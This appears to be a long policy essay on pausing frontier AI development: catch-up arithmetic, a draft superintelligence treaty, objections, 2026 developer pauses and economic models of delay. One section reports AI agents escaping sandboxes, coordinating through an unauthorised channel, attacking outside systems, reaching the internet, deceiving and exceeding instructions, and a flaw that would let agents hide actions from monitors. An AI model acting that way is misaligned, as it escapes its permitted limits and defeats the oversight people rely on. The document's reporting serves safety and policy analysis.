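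Suppose the leading developers stop and a project outside the agreement has a fraction *s* of the leader's computing power. If the computing power needed for a given performance falls by a factor of *a* each year, the project catches up after

*t* = ln(1/*s*) / ln(*a*) years.

With 10 percent of the leader's computing power and a threefold fall each year, this is ln(10)/ln(3), or about 2.1 years.

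| Yearly fall in computing power needed | Catch-up time with 10% of the leader's computing power | Catch-up time with 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1.8-fold | 3.9 years | 7.8 years |
| Threefold | 2.1 years | 4.2 years |
| Sixfold | 1.3 years | 2.6 years |

Carlsmith relies on an estimate by Ho and colleagues (2024) that the computing power needed halves about every eight months, a 2.8-fold fall each year. Their 95 percent interval is 5 to 14 months, or 5.3-fold to 1.8-fold a year. A sixfold annual fall is a little faster than this range, but their data end in 2023 and the field has changed since then.

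More recent evidence suggests that followers can be very close behind. Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem* cites a September 2026 Mozilla report that put open-weight models, which anyone can download, just over four months behind the leading closed American models. That gap reflects more than algorithms, because the followers also buy more chips and can learn from the leaders' products. But the whole gap is the relevant measure for a government deciding how long its own developers could safely stop.

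A pause would itself change how fast algorithms improve. Carlsmith expects them to improve more slowly if fewer people work on them and researchers have less computing power for experiments. The outside project would also have fewer new ideas to copy. But AI systems may soon do much of the research, which could make progress faster than anything in the historical data. The outside project may also acquire more chips. If it doubles its computing power each year while algorithms improve threefold a year, it gains on the leader by a factor of six each year and catches up in 1.3 years instead of 2.1.

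A project that catches up with a paused leader may still be unable to cause a catastrophe, since the leader presumably stopped before reaching that capability. If a catastrophic system would take ten times as much computing power as the leader's best model, a project with 10 percent of the leader's computing power has to make up a factor of 100. At threefold growth a year, that takes 4.2 years. Carlsmith guesses that a large coalition could be reasonably confident of preventing world-ending AI for at least a few years. He thinks those years would be the most valuable for alignment research, because researchers would make the easiest discoveries first.

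Governments can prolong the effect by lowering the limit as algorithms improve. A limit of 10^24 operations that fell threefold a year would reach 10^22 after about 4.2 years. By then it would cover many more projects, which supports Narayanan and Kapoor's objection about intrusive enforcement, at least for restrictions that must last for decades.

### A draft treaty

In late 2025, tens of thousands of people signed a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that developers could build it safely and keep control of it, and until the public firmly supported the attempt. In September 2026, Alex Sobel introduced a bill in the British Parliament to ban superintelligence, and Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced one in the US Congress.

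In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (formerly the Singularity Institute) describe what a global prohibition might involve. The United States and China would lead a coalition, and the halt might last for decades.

The draft would prohibit training runs above 10^24 operations. Developers would need approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24, and could carry out smaller ones freely. The upper limit is one hundredth of the threshold in the FRONTIER Act. Some existing models exceeded it in training, such as the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, which used about 4 × 10^24 operations. People could keep using existing models, but nobody could train another on that scale.

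To enforce this, the coalition would track new chips, find existing ones, and inspect every large group of chips. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored facility. *What Would It Take to Shut Down Global AI Development?*, from If Anyone Builds It, argues that stopping the production of new AI chips would be simple, because inspectors would have to watch only a few key suppliers. It would be harder to check that people used existing chips only to run weak models.

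The limit on chips fits the limits on training fairly well. At half their peak speed, 16 H100s carry out about 8 × 10^15 operations per second. A small hidden project with these chips could avoid the approval process and pass 10^22 operations in about two weeks, but it would need about four years to reach 10^24. This protection weakens as algorithms improve. If they become three times as efficient each year, then after two years a run of 1.1 × 10^23 operations would produce a model as good as 10^24 does today, and the same 16 chips could finish it in a little over five months.

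Scher and colleagues therefore also want to prohibit some research on algorithms, which is much harder to verify. The United States might be able to see whether China is building a data centre, but not whether a dozen people in an office are improving a training method. Carlsmith thinks the surveillance needed to rule this out would be far more frightening than monitoring chips. Scher and colleagues say they would keep the restrictions as narrow as possible, but inspectors would still have to find a secret project before they could tell whether the restrictions covered it.

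They insist on a worldwide agreement because smaller ones would soon fail. They estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months. An agreement between the United States and China without global enforcement would probably last a couple of years before another country caught up.

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their proposed treaty would give up beneficial AI and the American lead, impose costs on industry, and risk exposing sensitive information. They accept these drawbacks because they think the alternative is a serious risk of extinction. They also acknowledge that governments do not yet have the political will to adopt the treaty.

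*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) describes a route that governments could begin sooner. Countries would first develop the ability to monitor and restrict dangerous AI work. They could later use that ability to halt frontier development until there was justified confidence that it could resume safely. A government unsure about the risk of extinction could support the first step, since it would keep the option of a halt open without stopping anyone yet. Buterin's emergency cut in computing power would need much the same preparation.

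### Objections and replies

Among people who already take the risk of losing control of AI seriously, the most common objection is that rival states will never show restraint. *The history, epistemology and strategy of technological restraint* responds that people have historically delayed or given up a surprisingly wide range of technologies, including some that looked strategically valuable and almost inevitable at the time. Historians may undercount these cases, because technologies that nobody deployed are hard to study. The essay presents this as a reason for slightly more optimism, but does not claim that restraint on AI would be easy or wise.

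Carlsmith worries more that restraint will concentrate power. He does not think this is a large problem for ordinary domestic regulation. The US Federal Aviation Administration certifies aircraft without building any, and several companies still compete to make them. A licensing body for AI could work the same way. But countries have no neutral body that they all trust to do this. Governments might instead merge their AI projects into one, or let a single military power impose the rules on everyone else.

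The draft treaty partly illustrates the problem, since its governing executive council would begin with only the United States and China. Scher and colleagues still think the risk of authoritarian rule would be lower than it is now, because an unrestrained race can also leave one company or government in control. Carlsmith suggests dividing oversight among independent bodies, requiring transparency, and making the powers expire unless governments renew them. An expiry date protects against permanent control, but a country that wants to resume the race could also use it as a convenient time to leave the agreement.

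Restraint could also help authoritarian states overtake democracies. Carlsmith thinks some supporters of restraint have dismissed this risk too quickly. If only democracies regulate, they lose ground. Even an agreement that binds everyone may give a country that is behind more time to catch up. In 2024, Amodei proposed one answer, which requires democracies to race before they can slow down. A coalition of democracies would gain a clear lead, partly by denying chips to its rivals, and then offer to share the benefits with countries that accept its terms.

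Leading in AI development can also endanger a country. Patell and Guest (2026) argue in *Demonstrating Restraint* that if other states see American AI as a severe enough threat, they may become more likely to take extreme preventive action against the United States. They suggest that the United States could reduce this risk by demonstrating that it would not use powerful AI to threaten another nation's survival. A country could in principle show this restraint in using AI while still developing it rapidly, but its rivals might find the promise easier to believe if it also slowed down.

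Green-lighting creates a more technical problem, the risk of leaks. Within one country, a company can show a regulator its safety case in confidence. If an international body has to approve an American model, the Americans may assume that whatever they show its staff will reach China, and the Chinese will have the same fear about their own models reaching the United States. Each leak helps secret projects and shortens the pause. If an outside project closes the gap by a factor of three each year, a leaked method that halves the computing power needed lets it catch up about seven and a half months sooner.

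Countries could avoid this by sharing all their methods, but the leader would then lose its advantage. They could also halt development without an approval procedure, which is simpler but leaves no agreed way to restart. Carlsmith hopes that AI systems might one day check a safety case without revealing its contents to the other side. Until someone shows that this works, green-lighting is much less plausible internationally than domestically.

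Nora Belrose argued in *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire* (2023) that a pause would lead to a sudden jump in AI capabilities when it ended. If developers stopped training larger models for two years, while the supply of chips doubled and algorithms became three times as efficient each year, they could then train a model with 36 times as much effective computing power as the last one. Without the pause, they would have reached that level gradually and could have studied the models in between. Belrose also thought that a pause would deprive alignment researchers of the systems they need, because they learn most from working with advanced models.

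Both problems depend on how the pause works. If it also stops the supply of chips from growing, the jump in this example is ninefold instead of 36-fold. If regulators then approve only threefold increases, developers have to stop once on the way up and study the intermediate model. Researchers can also continue to study existing models during the pause. But these replies hold only if somebody controls how the pause ends. If an agreement collapses because one country leaves, everyone will hurry to use whatever chips and methods they have, and Belrose's prediction is likely to be right.

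### What developers did in 2026

AI developers have so far restrained themselves only individually, and mostly after losing control of their own models. In July 2026, OpenAI agents escaped an isolated test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Exame's *Cientista-chefe da OpenAI propõe limite até IA ser mais segura* (2026) cites an investigation by METR, an independent evaluator, which found that about 1,200 agents communicated through an unauthorised channel and about 700 took part in the attack.

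*Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, which OpenAI published on 18 August, cited this incident and early evidence that the company's forthcoming model, Astra, might have reached the "Critical" level of hacking ability in OpenAI's safety framework. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), OpenAI had paused reinforcement learning (rewarding a model for good results) for two weeks on the latest models it meant to deploy. It used the time to strengthen its research environments and expand its monitoring. OpenAI kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August and began to release Astra in early September.

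OpenAI reported that the work caused significant costs and delays to its frontier research, and the new monitoring added an estimated 20 percent to the computing power needed to run the models it covered. Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that the company also shifted resources towards safety, so this pause combined restriction with constructive work, as Carlsmith recommends.

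On 20 September, an OpenAI research model in training used a faulty network setting to get limited access to the internet, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* reports that the model reached an outside chatbot from an environment that was supposed to have no internet access. OpenAI again stopped training its most capable models.

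During this second pause, which lasted 11 days, OpenAI set teams of its own agents to attack its research systems. After the July incident, the company had kept a few network connections for tasks such as logging and authentication, and the agents found weaknesses in almost all of these services. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes OpenAI as saying that agents had been able to "escape sandboxes, move between systems, and reach the live internet". OpenAI repaired the faults and resumed training on 1 October. It now trains frontier models without internet access and intends to do so until it judges its safeguards adequate. It has also built a control that can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds.

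These results are good evidence that even a short pause can improve safety if engineers know what to look for. They also show how easily a developer can restart too soon, since the next escape came less than a month after OpenAI decided to restart its largest run. The repairs made it harder for a model to escape but did much less to produce models that would not attempt it.

OpenAI faced that problem more directly with GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Jackson reports in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (2026) that the model did badly on alignment tests. It was more prone than earlier models to deceive and to exceed its instructions while pursuing a task. OpenAI dropped the release, but on 17 November it released GPT-6.2 Astra (Exame, *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas*, 2026), so its customers waited only a few weeks longer than planned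 for a successor to GPT-6 Astra.

OpenAI has since made approval routine. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes a safety review that a model must pass before it moves from research to use by employees, and another before public release. The company acknowledges that these requirements slow its releases. The process resembles Carlsmith's green-lighting, except that the developer sets the standard and judges its own compliance.

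Anthropic also held back some of its work, although it had dropped an earlier pledge to pause. On 30 July, it disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations during badly configured tests. It then halted cyber evaluations that reached outside its own systems, and paused its riskier reinforcement learning environments for several weeks. It separately delayed pretraining by at least six weeks, longer than OpenAI's two general pauses combined. Anthropic told the news site Axios that keeping a model inside the company does not eliminate the risk. The incidents at both companies support this, because they happened during testing and training, where a rule that restricted only releases would not have prevented them.

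All these pauses were short compared with the four-month lead over open-weight models that Mozilla estimated. In Carlsmith's terms, the companies were burning part of a lead. They could do this without falling behind the open-weight developers, although each risked losing ground to the other. A pause long enough to solve alignment would probably last many times as long as the lead.

The companies' leaders have therefore begun to ask for collective restraint. They usually speak of "pacing" development, as in the July 2026 letter "Pacing the Frontier" and Amodei's September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Amodei proposed that developers admit embedded evaluators, that the industry coordinate its pace, and that governments cooperate globally. Embedded evaluators work inside a developer but belong to an outside organisation, and they can check the developer's claims about safety. Anthropic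 committed to admitting them without waiting for anyone else, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised that OpenAI would do the same.

Evaluators can help even before there is an agreement to enforce. METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, carried out a pilot review of OpenAI's internal systems in 2026. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that they found several new weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had repaired all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but they said they had not verified the repairs. Evaluators still depend on a company's goodwill if they can find faults but cannot check the repairs or delay a training run until the repairs are made. Jackson argues more broadly that OpenAI probably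 made the right decision about GPT-6.1 Astra, but that a private company should not have been the one to make it.

On 22 November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed limits that all developers would promise not to cross until they could better understand and monitor AI behaviour. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI chief scientist urges industry limits on AI development*, he warned that AI could speed up its own development as soon as 2027, and Altman endorsed the proposal.

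Pachocki would base the limits partly on perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts the next token. A model with a perplexity of 2 is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens. OpenAI reports the logarithm of perplexity, measured on a fixed sample of its own code. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. Pachocki thinks new abilities may appear between 0.68 and 0.70, though he does not know which ones. If these are natural logarithms, as is usual, that range corresponds to a perplexity of about 2.0, compared with about 2.7 for GPT-3.5.

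Developers could get around a limit on computing power by improving their pretraining algorithms, but this would not get them around a perplexity limit, because an algorithm that makes the model better at prediction also lowers its perplexity. But perplexity depends on the text a model has to predict, and each company has different data. Training after pretraining can also make a model more capable without changing the perplexity measured earlier. Pachocki therefore wants to combine perplexity with other measurements. He has not proposed a number or a start date for the first limit, and no other company has agreed to one.

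Commercial interest complicates these appeals. Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopolies, told Tom's Hardware that many of the companies' views about safety are "very genuinely held", but that cheaper rivals also threaten their business. OpenAI reportedly supports tighter restrictions on China's access to advanced chips, which would slow some of those rivals. A common limit could also protect the leaders if it stopped others from catching up, though they could lose their lead if it stopped only the companies closest to it. Legislators can judge a proposal partly by whether it would bind the company proposing it, but they can't yet judge Pachocki's this way because he hasn't named a number.

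## The argument that waiting costs lives and progress

A limit on dangerous AI may also postpone the good that AI would do. The argument against delay has three steps:

1. Advanced AI would bring very large benefits, such as cures for most diseases.
2. While people wait for it, they keep dying, and other dangers such as nuclear war continue.
3. Delay is therefore justified only if it lowers the risk from AI by more than it costs.

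People can accept all three steps and still disagree about how long to wait, because they disagree about whose losses count. Bostrom worked through the argument in 2003 and again in 2026, counting different people each time, and came to nearly opposite conclusions.

### Safety before speed

In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) took the standpoint of a utilitarian who wants as many good lives as possible, including lives that have not begun. He supposed that a very advanced civilisation could settle the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes ours, and support 10 billion people around each of its roughly 10^13 stars. Every second of delay would then mean the loss of more than ten trillion possible lives.

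Extinction would be far worse than delay because it would lose all those lives, so the losses from delay are not an overwhelming reason to hurry. Galaxies last for billions of years. If people could use their resources for one billion years, a 1 percent chance of losing everything would be as bad, on average, as a delay of 10 million years. Bostrom concluded that lowering existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than 10 million years.

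He reached a different conclusion for people with a person-affecting view, who care about those who exist or will exist anyway and see no loss in a life that never begins. For them, the people alive today, and not just humanity as a whole, have to survive to enjoy the benefits. Many of those people will die of old age if progress is slow, so someone with this view has to weigh that danger against the danger of a catastrophe.

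### Risky surgery

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) compares in detail the risks of developing superintelligence with the risks of waiting. He likens developing it to a dangerous operation for severe heart disease, rather than to Russian roulette, as some writers do. The operation might kill the patient at once, but without it the disease eventually will. He argues that a world without superintelligence is not safe either, since about 170,000 people die every day.

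His simplest model offers only two choices, to launch a superintelligence now or never. Without it, he assumes, people have an average of 40 years left. If the launch succeeds, medicine keeps everyone's yearly risk of death as low as that of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07 percent, which gives an average of 1,400 years. If it fails, everyone dies. With a probability of failure *x*, launching raises life expectancy when

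(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40.

This is true for any *x* below about 97 percent.

The result depends heavily on the life expectancy of 1,400 years. If superintelligence added only 20 years, so that survivors could expect 60, the limit would be 1 − 40/60, or 33 percent. Some readers thought Bostrom considered a 97 percent risk acceptable. He replied in an online discussion that the model shows only under what conditions life expectancy rises. The model also leaves out the most obvious alternative, waiting until a launch is safer.

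### The price of a year's delay

Suppose the risk of catastrophe is 20 percent today. People who launch now have an 80 percent chance of surviving. If they wait, they have to survive the year and then the launch. Ignoring the value of the year itself, waiting pays if

(1 − *m*) × (1 − *p*₁) > 1 − *p*₀,

where *m* is the chance of dying during the year, *p*₀ is the risk of launching now and *p*₁ is the risk a year later.

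At Carlsmith's yearly mortality of 0.75 percent, a year's delay is worthwhile if it cuts the risk by more than about 0.6 percentage points, from 20 percent to below 19.4 percent. At Bostrom's mortality of 2.5 percent, it has to cut the risk by about 2.1 points. Counting the value of the year spent waiting would hardly change these thresholds if success brings 1,400 years of life, since one year is only 0.07 percent of that.

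The higher the risk from a launch, the less a delay has to reduce that risk to save lives overall. If the risk is 90 percent and 0.75 percent of people die during the delay, a reduction of less than 0.1 percentage points is enough, because most of the people who die while waiting would have died in the launch anyway.

Carlsmith gets an annual mortality rate of 0.75 percent by dividing about 60 million deaths a year by 8 billion people, while Bostrom gets 2.5 percent by dividing 1 by the 40 years that the average person has left. Carlsmith suspects that Bostrom's figure is much too high, but says he has not fully traced the difference. The figures differ because Bostrom treats the death rate as constant. The people now alive will die at a lower rate at first and a higher rate as they age, so a constant 2.5 percent gives the right average remaining lifetime but too many deaths in the early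 years. For a delay of a few years, 0.75 percent is the better figure, and it roughly matches Bostrom's own count of 170,000 deaths a day, or about 62 million a year.

The choice makes a large difference in Bostrom's second model, in which the risk falls by a fixed fraction every year. He looks for the launch date that gives existing people the most expected years of life. It comes when the risk has fallen to

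(*m*₀ − *m*₁) / (*m*₀ + *r*),

where *m*₀ and *m*₁ are the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch, and *r* is the rate at which the risk falls. The table applies this formula to a starting risk of 20 percent.

| Yearly fall in the risk | Best delay at 2.5% mortality | Best delay at 0.75% mortality |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | None | 10.7 years |
| 10% | 8 months | 11.4 years |
| 20% | 3.2 years | 8.6 years |
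| 50% | 2.6 years | 4.4 years |
| 90% | 1.3 years | 1.8 years |

When safety improves very quickly, only a short wait is useful. When it improves very slowly, waiting gains people little, so they might as well launch early. The longest delays are best when safety improves at a moderate rate. Nobody has measured how quickly the risk is falling, so we don't know which row applies. People can also change the rate by doing more safety research.

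Carlsmith makes the same comparison for civilisation as a whole, using his figure of 0.1 percent a year for existential catastrophes from other causes. That is roughly 10 percent per century, which he rounded up from the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate of about 6 percent. If AI carries a 20 percent risk, a year's delay is worthwhile when it cuts that risk by more than about 0.08 percentage points. This threshold is far lower than the one that counts only people now alive.

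This also limits the conclusion of *Astronomical Waste*. Its figure of 10 million years accounts only for the time lost by waiting. If every year of waiting also carries a 0.1 percent risk of its own, cutting a 20 percent risk by one point justifies only about 12 years of delay. So even someone who counts every future life has a reason not to wait indefinitely.

Carlsmith thinks the yearly risk could rise above 0.1 percent if AI helps more people make biological weapons, which would make waiting more dangerous. But he also expects that other serious dangers could remain for some years after a safe superintelligence arrives. In that case, an earlier launch would prevent fewer catastrophes than the calculation assumes.

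### Discounting, better lives and the worse off

Bostrom then adds a discount rate to his model, which gives a benefit less weight the later it comes. In the table's case where mortality is 2.5 percent and the risk falls by a tenth each year, the best delay without discounting is eight months. A discount rate of 3 percent lengthens that delay to about 2.6 years, because the distant centuries that success would bring count for less.

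Discounting can have the opposite effect if superintelligence also makes life better. If life after the launch is twice as good as life now, the same 3 percent discount rate reduces the best delay to zero, because people are impatient for the better life to begin. Improving the quality of life beyond that has little effect, because almost all the value already lies in reaching the launch alive.

Risk aversion favours waiting. Few people would accept a coin toss that either doubled their remaining years or killed them at once, even though on average they would lose no years. When Bostrom allows for this, the best delays become somewhat longer.

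Bostrom argues that giving extra weight to the interests of the worse off, by contrast, favors launching sooner. People who are old or ill may not live to see a safer launch, and people whose lives are very hard have less to lose from a failed one.

This would change if people thought a full life lasts about 70 years and further years add little. The young would then have the most to lose, since a failed launch could deprive them of decades the old have already had. Bostrom rejects this view because he thinks people undervalue later years only when they picture them as years of illness and loneliness. He cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, in which more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year for excellent health.

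### Moving fast and then pausing

Bostrom's more elaborate models divide the time before launch into two phases. In the first, nobody can yet build the dangerous system, so researchers have to study weaker ones. In the second, the system exists but its developers have not released it. He expects safety to improve very quickly for the first weeks or months of the second phase, because researchers can test the real system and use it in their work, and then more slowly as they run out of easy discoveries.

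If this is right, a pause is most valuable just after the system becomes available. In many of his scenarios, the best pause lasts a few months to a few years. In some, hurrying through the first phase is also worthwhile, because the rapid safety work starts sooner and fewer people die before the launch. He summarizes this policy as "swift to harbor, slow to berth."

He also considers developers who do not know how dangerous their system is and have to test it. In his model, a system fails each test with a probability equal to its risk. A system with a 10 percent risk passes 90 percent of the time and one with a 20 percent risk passes 80 percent, so a single test barely distinguishes them, but a very dangerous system will fail repeatedly. The best plan is then close to green-lighting, because developers launch after enough good results and otherwise keep working, instead of setting a launch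 date in advance.

The case for hurrying through the first phase is weaker than the case for the pause. Bostrom's models put all the risk at launch, so in them a system that its developers are still testing endangers nobody. But the incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026 happened during testing and training. If a superintelligence could escape in the same way, the second phase would be dangerous too, and reaching it with less safety knowledge would be a serious mistake.

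The early burst of safety progress is also an assumption. OpenAI's 11-day pause in September gives it some support, since the company quickly found many faults once it looked. But those were mostly faults in containment, and finding out why a model tries to escape may take much longer.

Someone also has to be able to stop at the last moment, when the pressure to launch is greatest. Bostrom notes that the leading developer is only a few months ahead, and he lists many ways a badly run pause could do harm. He says his analysis alone does not support any particular policy.

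### Future generations and consent

In *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström, a Swedish mathematician, objects that Bostrom counts only people who are alive today. A failed launch would also prevent every later generation from existing, which was the central concern of *Astronomical Waste*. Carlsmith is more sympathetic to the calculation but calls it a glaring moral omission to ignore future people when deciding about a risk to the entire future.

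Even a modest concern for future people favors a later launch, because Bostrom's best launch date is only slightly better than much later ones. In the case with 2.5 percent mortality and an extinction risk that starts at 20 percent and falls by a tenth each year, an immediate launch gives existing people an average of 1,120 more years. Waiting the ideal eight months adds less than one year to that. Waiting five years instead would lower the average to about 1,094, a loss of just over 2 percent, but would also lower the risk of extinction from about 19 percent to 12. People willing to give up a tenth of their expected years for future generations could wait nearly 11 years, by which time the risk would be about 6 percent.

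Häggström also thinks Bostrom ignores what living people want. He expects that most people would refuse even a 1 percent chance of being killed by AI in 2030 in exchange for the prospect of living to 1,000. He cites no survey, but Carlsmith points to some evidence in how people behave. If Bostrom's model described their interests correctly, people should be obsessed with staying alive until superintelligence arrives, and they clearly are not. People may be wrong about what is good for them, but Häggström thinks gambling with their lives on that basis would be an extreme kind of paternalism.

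His main demand is informed consent. He accepts that requiring everyone on Earth to agree would amount to a ban, so he asks for the consent of a solid majority of the world's population. This exposes a weakness in the comparison with surgery, because a patient can refuse his own operation, but people who objected to a launch would still be subject to it.

The risks and benefits might also fall on different people. Bostrom's average assumes that everyone who survives gets the new medicine. A poor person who never got it would face the same risk of death as everyone else but gain much less. Bostrom says unequal benefits between countries and individuals are outside the scope of his paper, but his argument that an early launch helps the worse off depends on them getting the medicine.

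Häggström accuses Bostrom of making a striking case for speed that readers will remember, while leaving himself able to tell critics that he was only working out what one moral view implies.

Bostrom wrote something similar in the online discussion. He said he would not endorse the person-affecting view as the whole truth, but that it may be one part of a more plausible view and is therefore worth examining. He pointed out that his earlier papers examined the opposite view, which counts all possible future people, and that governments follow that view even less, since they spend much more on living citizens than on people who might exist in thousands of years. He agreed that people want their children to have long and happy lives, but noted that they want the same for their parents, who have less time to wait.

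These replies are a fair defence of writing the paper, but they do not show that anyone should act on its results, because the calculation leaves out a reason for caution held by people who want humanity to continue after their own death. Bostrom accepts that this wish needs a separate analysis. He had planned to include one, but left it for future work that he said might never get done.

### Whether the benefits need the dangerous systems

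The argument against delay assumes that people have to launch the dangerous system to get the benefits. If safer systems can provide many of those benefits, a rule could hold back the dangerous one with much less loss. Aguirre's case for tool AI relies on this possibility, but Carlsmith guesses that people would have to give up more of the benefits than Aguirre hopes.

Better medicine would also reduce the number of people who die during the wait. If narrower tools halved yearly mortality from 0.75 percent, a year's delay would be worthwhile if it cut a 20 percent risk by 0.3 percentage points, instead of 0.6. Bostrom imagines people becoming confident that treatments available within five years would slow age-related decline by 90 percent. They might then prefer to wait 50 years for a much safer launch, since fewer of them would die during that delay than die in ten years now.

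He doubts that AI tools will cut mortality soon, because new treatments have to pass long clinical trials and then reach people around the world. This is a good reason for doubt, but superintelligence might face some of the same delays, yet his model assumes that mortality falls as soon as the launch succeeds.

### Economic models of growth and risk

Jones (2023), an economist, asks a similar question about income in *The A.I. Dilemma*, later published in a journal as *The AI Dilemma* (2024). The paper begins with an AI that raises income by 10 percent a year but carries a 1 percent yearly risk of extinction. For an average American, Jones values a year of life at about $250,000, or six times yearly consumption. The expected loss from using the AI for one more year is therefore 1 percent of six years' consumption, or 6 percent of one year's consumption. That is less than the 10 percent gain,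 so on these numbers people should keep using the AI for now.

People should stop using the AI when they become rich enough to value a year of life at ten times their consumption. How soon that happens depends on how quickly extra income loses its value to them. If it loses value slowly, as economists often assume, they should use the AI for 40 years, which would raise their income 55-fold and carry a one-in-three chance of extinction. If it loses value faster, they should stop after four and a half years, with a 57 percent rise in income and a 4 percent chance of extinction. In that case, if the yearly risk were 2 percent, the first year would cost 12 percent of consumption, so they should not use the AI at all.

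A second model calculates the largest one-time risk of extinction that people should accept to adopt AI. In the table, a higher γ means that extra income loses its value faster.

| γ | 10% growth | Infinite income | 10% growth and half the mortality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

When γ is 2 or 3, even infinite income justifies only a small risk of extinction, because there is a limit to how much better money can make a person's life. Medicine can justify a larger risk because it adds years of life, which people can weigh directly against the years they would lose to extinction. The case for accepting a large risk therefore depends much more on medicine than on wealth.

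Jones also finds that caring more about the future can make people accept a larger risk. If AI halves mortality and people hardly discount the future, they should accept a risk above 90 percent. This seems to contradict *Astronomical Waste* because Jones's second model only compares adopting AI with never adopting it. Later generations would also benefit from longer lives, so they would lose a great deal if AI were never adopted. They would lose much less from a delay of a few years, because they could still have the medicine when they were born.

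Jones notes that his models leave out safety research, which might make delay the best choice. Houlden's extension of *The AI Dilemma* (2024) accounts for safety progress during a pause. In August 2025, Houlden reported an error in the code behind his results on pauses. With the corrected code, a pause of some length is best under some of his assumptions.

Jones also warns that his models treat a 10 percent chance of extinction as no worse than the certain death of 10 percent of the population. Bostrom's models do the same. Many people think extinction is worse, and they should accept less risk than either author calculates.

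Acemoglu and Lensman (2023), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, reach a more cautious result by assuming that society can learn over time how harmful a technology is. In their model, adoption should start slowly and speed up. If the harm grows in proportion to the technology's productivity, faster growth is a reason to adopt it more slowly. Jones adds that this case for delay depends on some of the harm being hard to reverse, because if people could easily undo it, they could adopt the technology first and learn from the results.

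Acemoglu and Lensman also find that companies adopt the technology too quickly when they do not pay for all the harm they cause. Quartz's *The economic case for slowing down AI* reports their tentative conclusion that slower deployment is probably better, and that combining a tax on machine learning with restrictions in particular industries might work best.

In *Existential Risk and Growth* (2020), later developed with Philip Trammell, Leopold Aschenbrenner gives an argument for speed that counts future generations. According to Jones and Bostrom, he assumes that economic activity creates existential risk and that spending on safety reduces it. People may now live in a "time of perils", rich enough to build dangerous technologies but not rich enough to spend heavily on protection. Faster growth could raise the risk for a while but get them through this period sooner, making humanity more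 likely to survive in the long run.

This result depends on richer societies choosing to spend more on safety, and on the danger increasing with the time people spend at each stage of development. These assumptions reasonably fit a risk such as nuclear war, which continues for as long as the weapons exist. They fit the launch of a superintelligence less well. If most of the danger comes from the launch itself, launching sooner does not reduce it and leaves less time to make the launch safe.

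## What rules have done to the pace of useful work

Economic models of AI usually assume that delay causes some loss. Measuring the loss from a real rule is harder, because a rule can delay work, move it elsewhere, end it, or redirect it towards a safer design.

Suppose a tool that reads medical scans would save 100 lives a year in Europe. If a new rule delays the tool by a year, 100 more people die. If the developer launches it in the United States instead, only American patients benefit. If the developer gives up, Europe loses 100 people a year until someone else builds a similar tool. But if the developer spends the year correcting a fault that makes the tool miss tumours in older patients, the better version may soon save enough extra lives to make up for the delay. A survey that asks companies whether regulation slowed them down would count all these cases the same way.

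How much a rule slows useful work also depends on whether it applies to frontier training or to everyday uses of AI. The EU's AI Act covers both. It regulates general-purpose models by their capabilities and other AI systems by the risks they pose (European Parliament, *AI Act*, 2025). The duties on models apply directly to a few large developers, though a developer that withholds a model also affects every business that wanted to build on it. The duties on high-risk systems, such as software that ranks job applicants, can apply to thousands of ordinary companies without slowing frontier training.

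### French companies with 49 employees

Some of the best evidence that rules can discourage invention comes from French labour law. A French company that reaches 50 employees must create a works council with a budget of at least 0.3 percent of payroll, set up a health and safety committee, and meet several other duties. *The impact of regulation on innovation* (Aghion, Bergeaud and Van Reenen, 2023) tests whether these duties discourage companies from inventing things that would make them grow.

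The share of companies that innovate falls sharply just below the threshold of 50 employees. Those companies might differ from others in some unrelated way, so Aghion and colleagues also looked at what happened when demand grew in a company's export markets for reasons outside its control. Companies usually innovate more when this happens, but those just below the threshold responded much less.

They then used a model of the economy to estimate the total effect. In this model, the duties act like a tax of about 2.6 percent on profits. They reduce innovation by about 5.7 percent and annual growth from 1.7 to 1.6 percent, which would leave the economy about 2 percent smaller after 20 years. ITIF (2021), a technology think tank, described an earlier draft as a study of higher taxes on larger companies, but the "tax" only expresses what the duties cost.

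Only patents for minor improvements fell. A company that was going to innovate anyway had reason to try something big enough to take it well past the threshold. The duties also shifted invention towards saving labour.

AI laws have thresholds too. A draft bill that two members of Congress published in June 2026 would put its main duties on frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). A company earning $480 million might put off growing to stay below that threshold. But very few companies build frontier models, and they expect to earn far more from the next model than they would pay an auditor. The French result is a better guide to duties on small companies that use AI. It doesn't show whether a safety rule is worthwhile, because the study measured innovation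 and the labour rules weren't meant to make inventions safer.

### Car exhausts and recombinant DNA

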